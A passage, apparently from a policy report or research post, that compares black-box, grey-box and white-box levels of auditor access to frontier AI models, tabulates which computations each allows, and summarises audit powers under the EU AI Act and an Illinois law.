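Several groups have proposed standard levels of access for auditors. RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that developers, evaluators and policymakers all use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues' *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines three access levels, the highest of which is white-box. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box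 GPAI Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes four types of access and lists the methods that each allows, including SAEs.

These levels mostly determine what an auditor can obtain from the model for each example. Limits on how the auditor may combine examples are a separate restriction, and the table shows both. Grey-box access here means access to token probabilities and to activations at a few approved layers.

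| How examples combine | Black-box: answers only | Grey-box: some internals | White-box: all internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass sums | Rate of harmful answers | Covariance at an approved layer | K-FAC, the Jacobian lens |
| Repeated sums | k-means on embedded answers | Logistic probe or SAE at an approved layer | EK-FAC, SAEs at every layer |
| Comparisons between examples | Near-duplicate answers | Nearest neighbours among activations | Similarity between documents' gradients |

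An auditor with black-box access who can keep every answer can run any computation in the first column. An auditor with white-box access who receives only a single approved total can run only the computations in the top right cell. An access agreement should therefore specify the information available for each example and the rules for combining and releasing it.

AVERI's four AI Assurance Levels range from audits with a fixed time limit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A higher level should give more confidence that the developer has left nothing out, but it doesn't directly determine which computations the auditor may run. For example, the auditor could train an SAE during a short audit, or compute only a few counts each day during a continuous one.

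An auditor who wants to know how a behaviour arose may also need more than access to the finished model. Computing influence scores, for instance, requires the training data. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has proposed separate access tiers for intermediate versions of the model, training data, and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. With the training-data tier, an auditor who also had gradients could compute influence scores.

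### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses access, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

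The wording of the access provision in Article 92 seems broad enough to cover an agreed computation inside the developer's systems, though it doesn't mention activations or enclaves. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what counts as appropriate in practice.

According to MINT Research, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission regular independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them.
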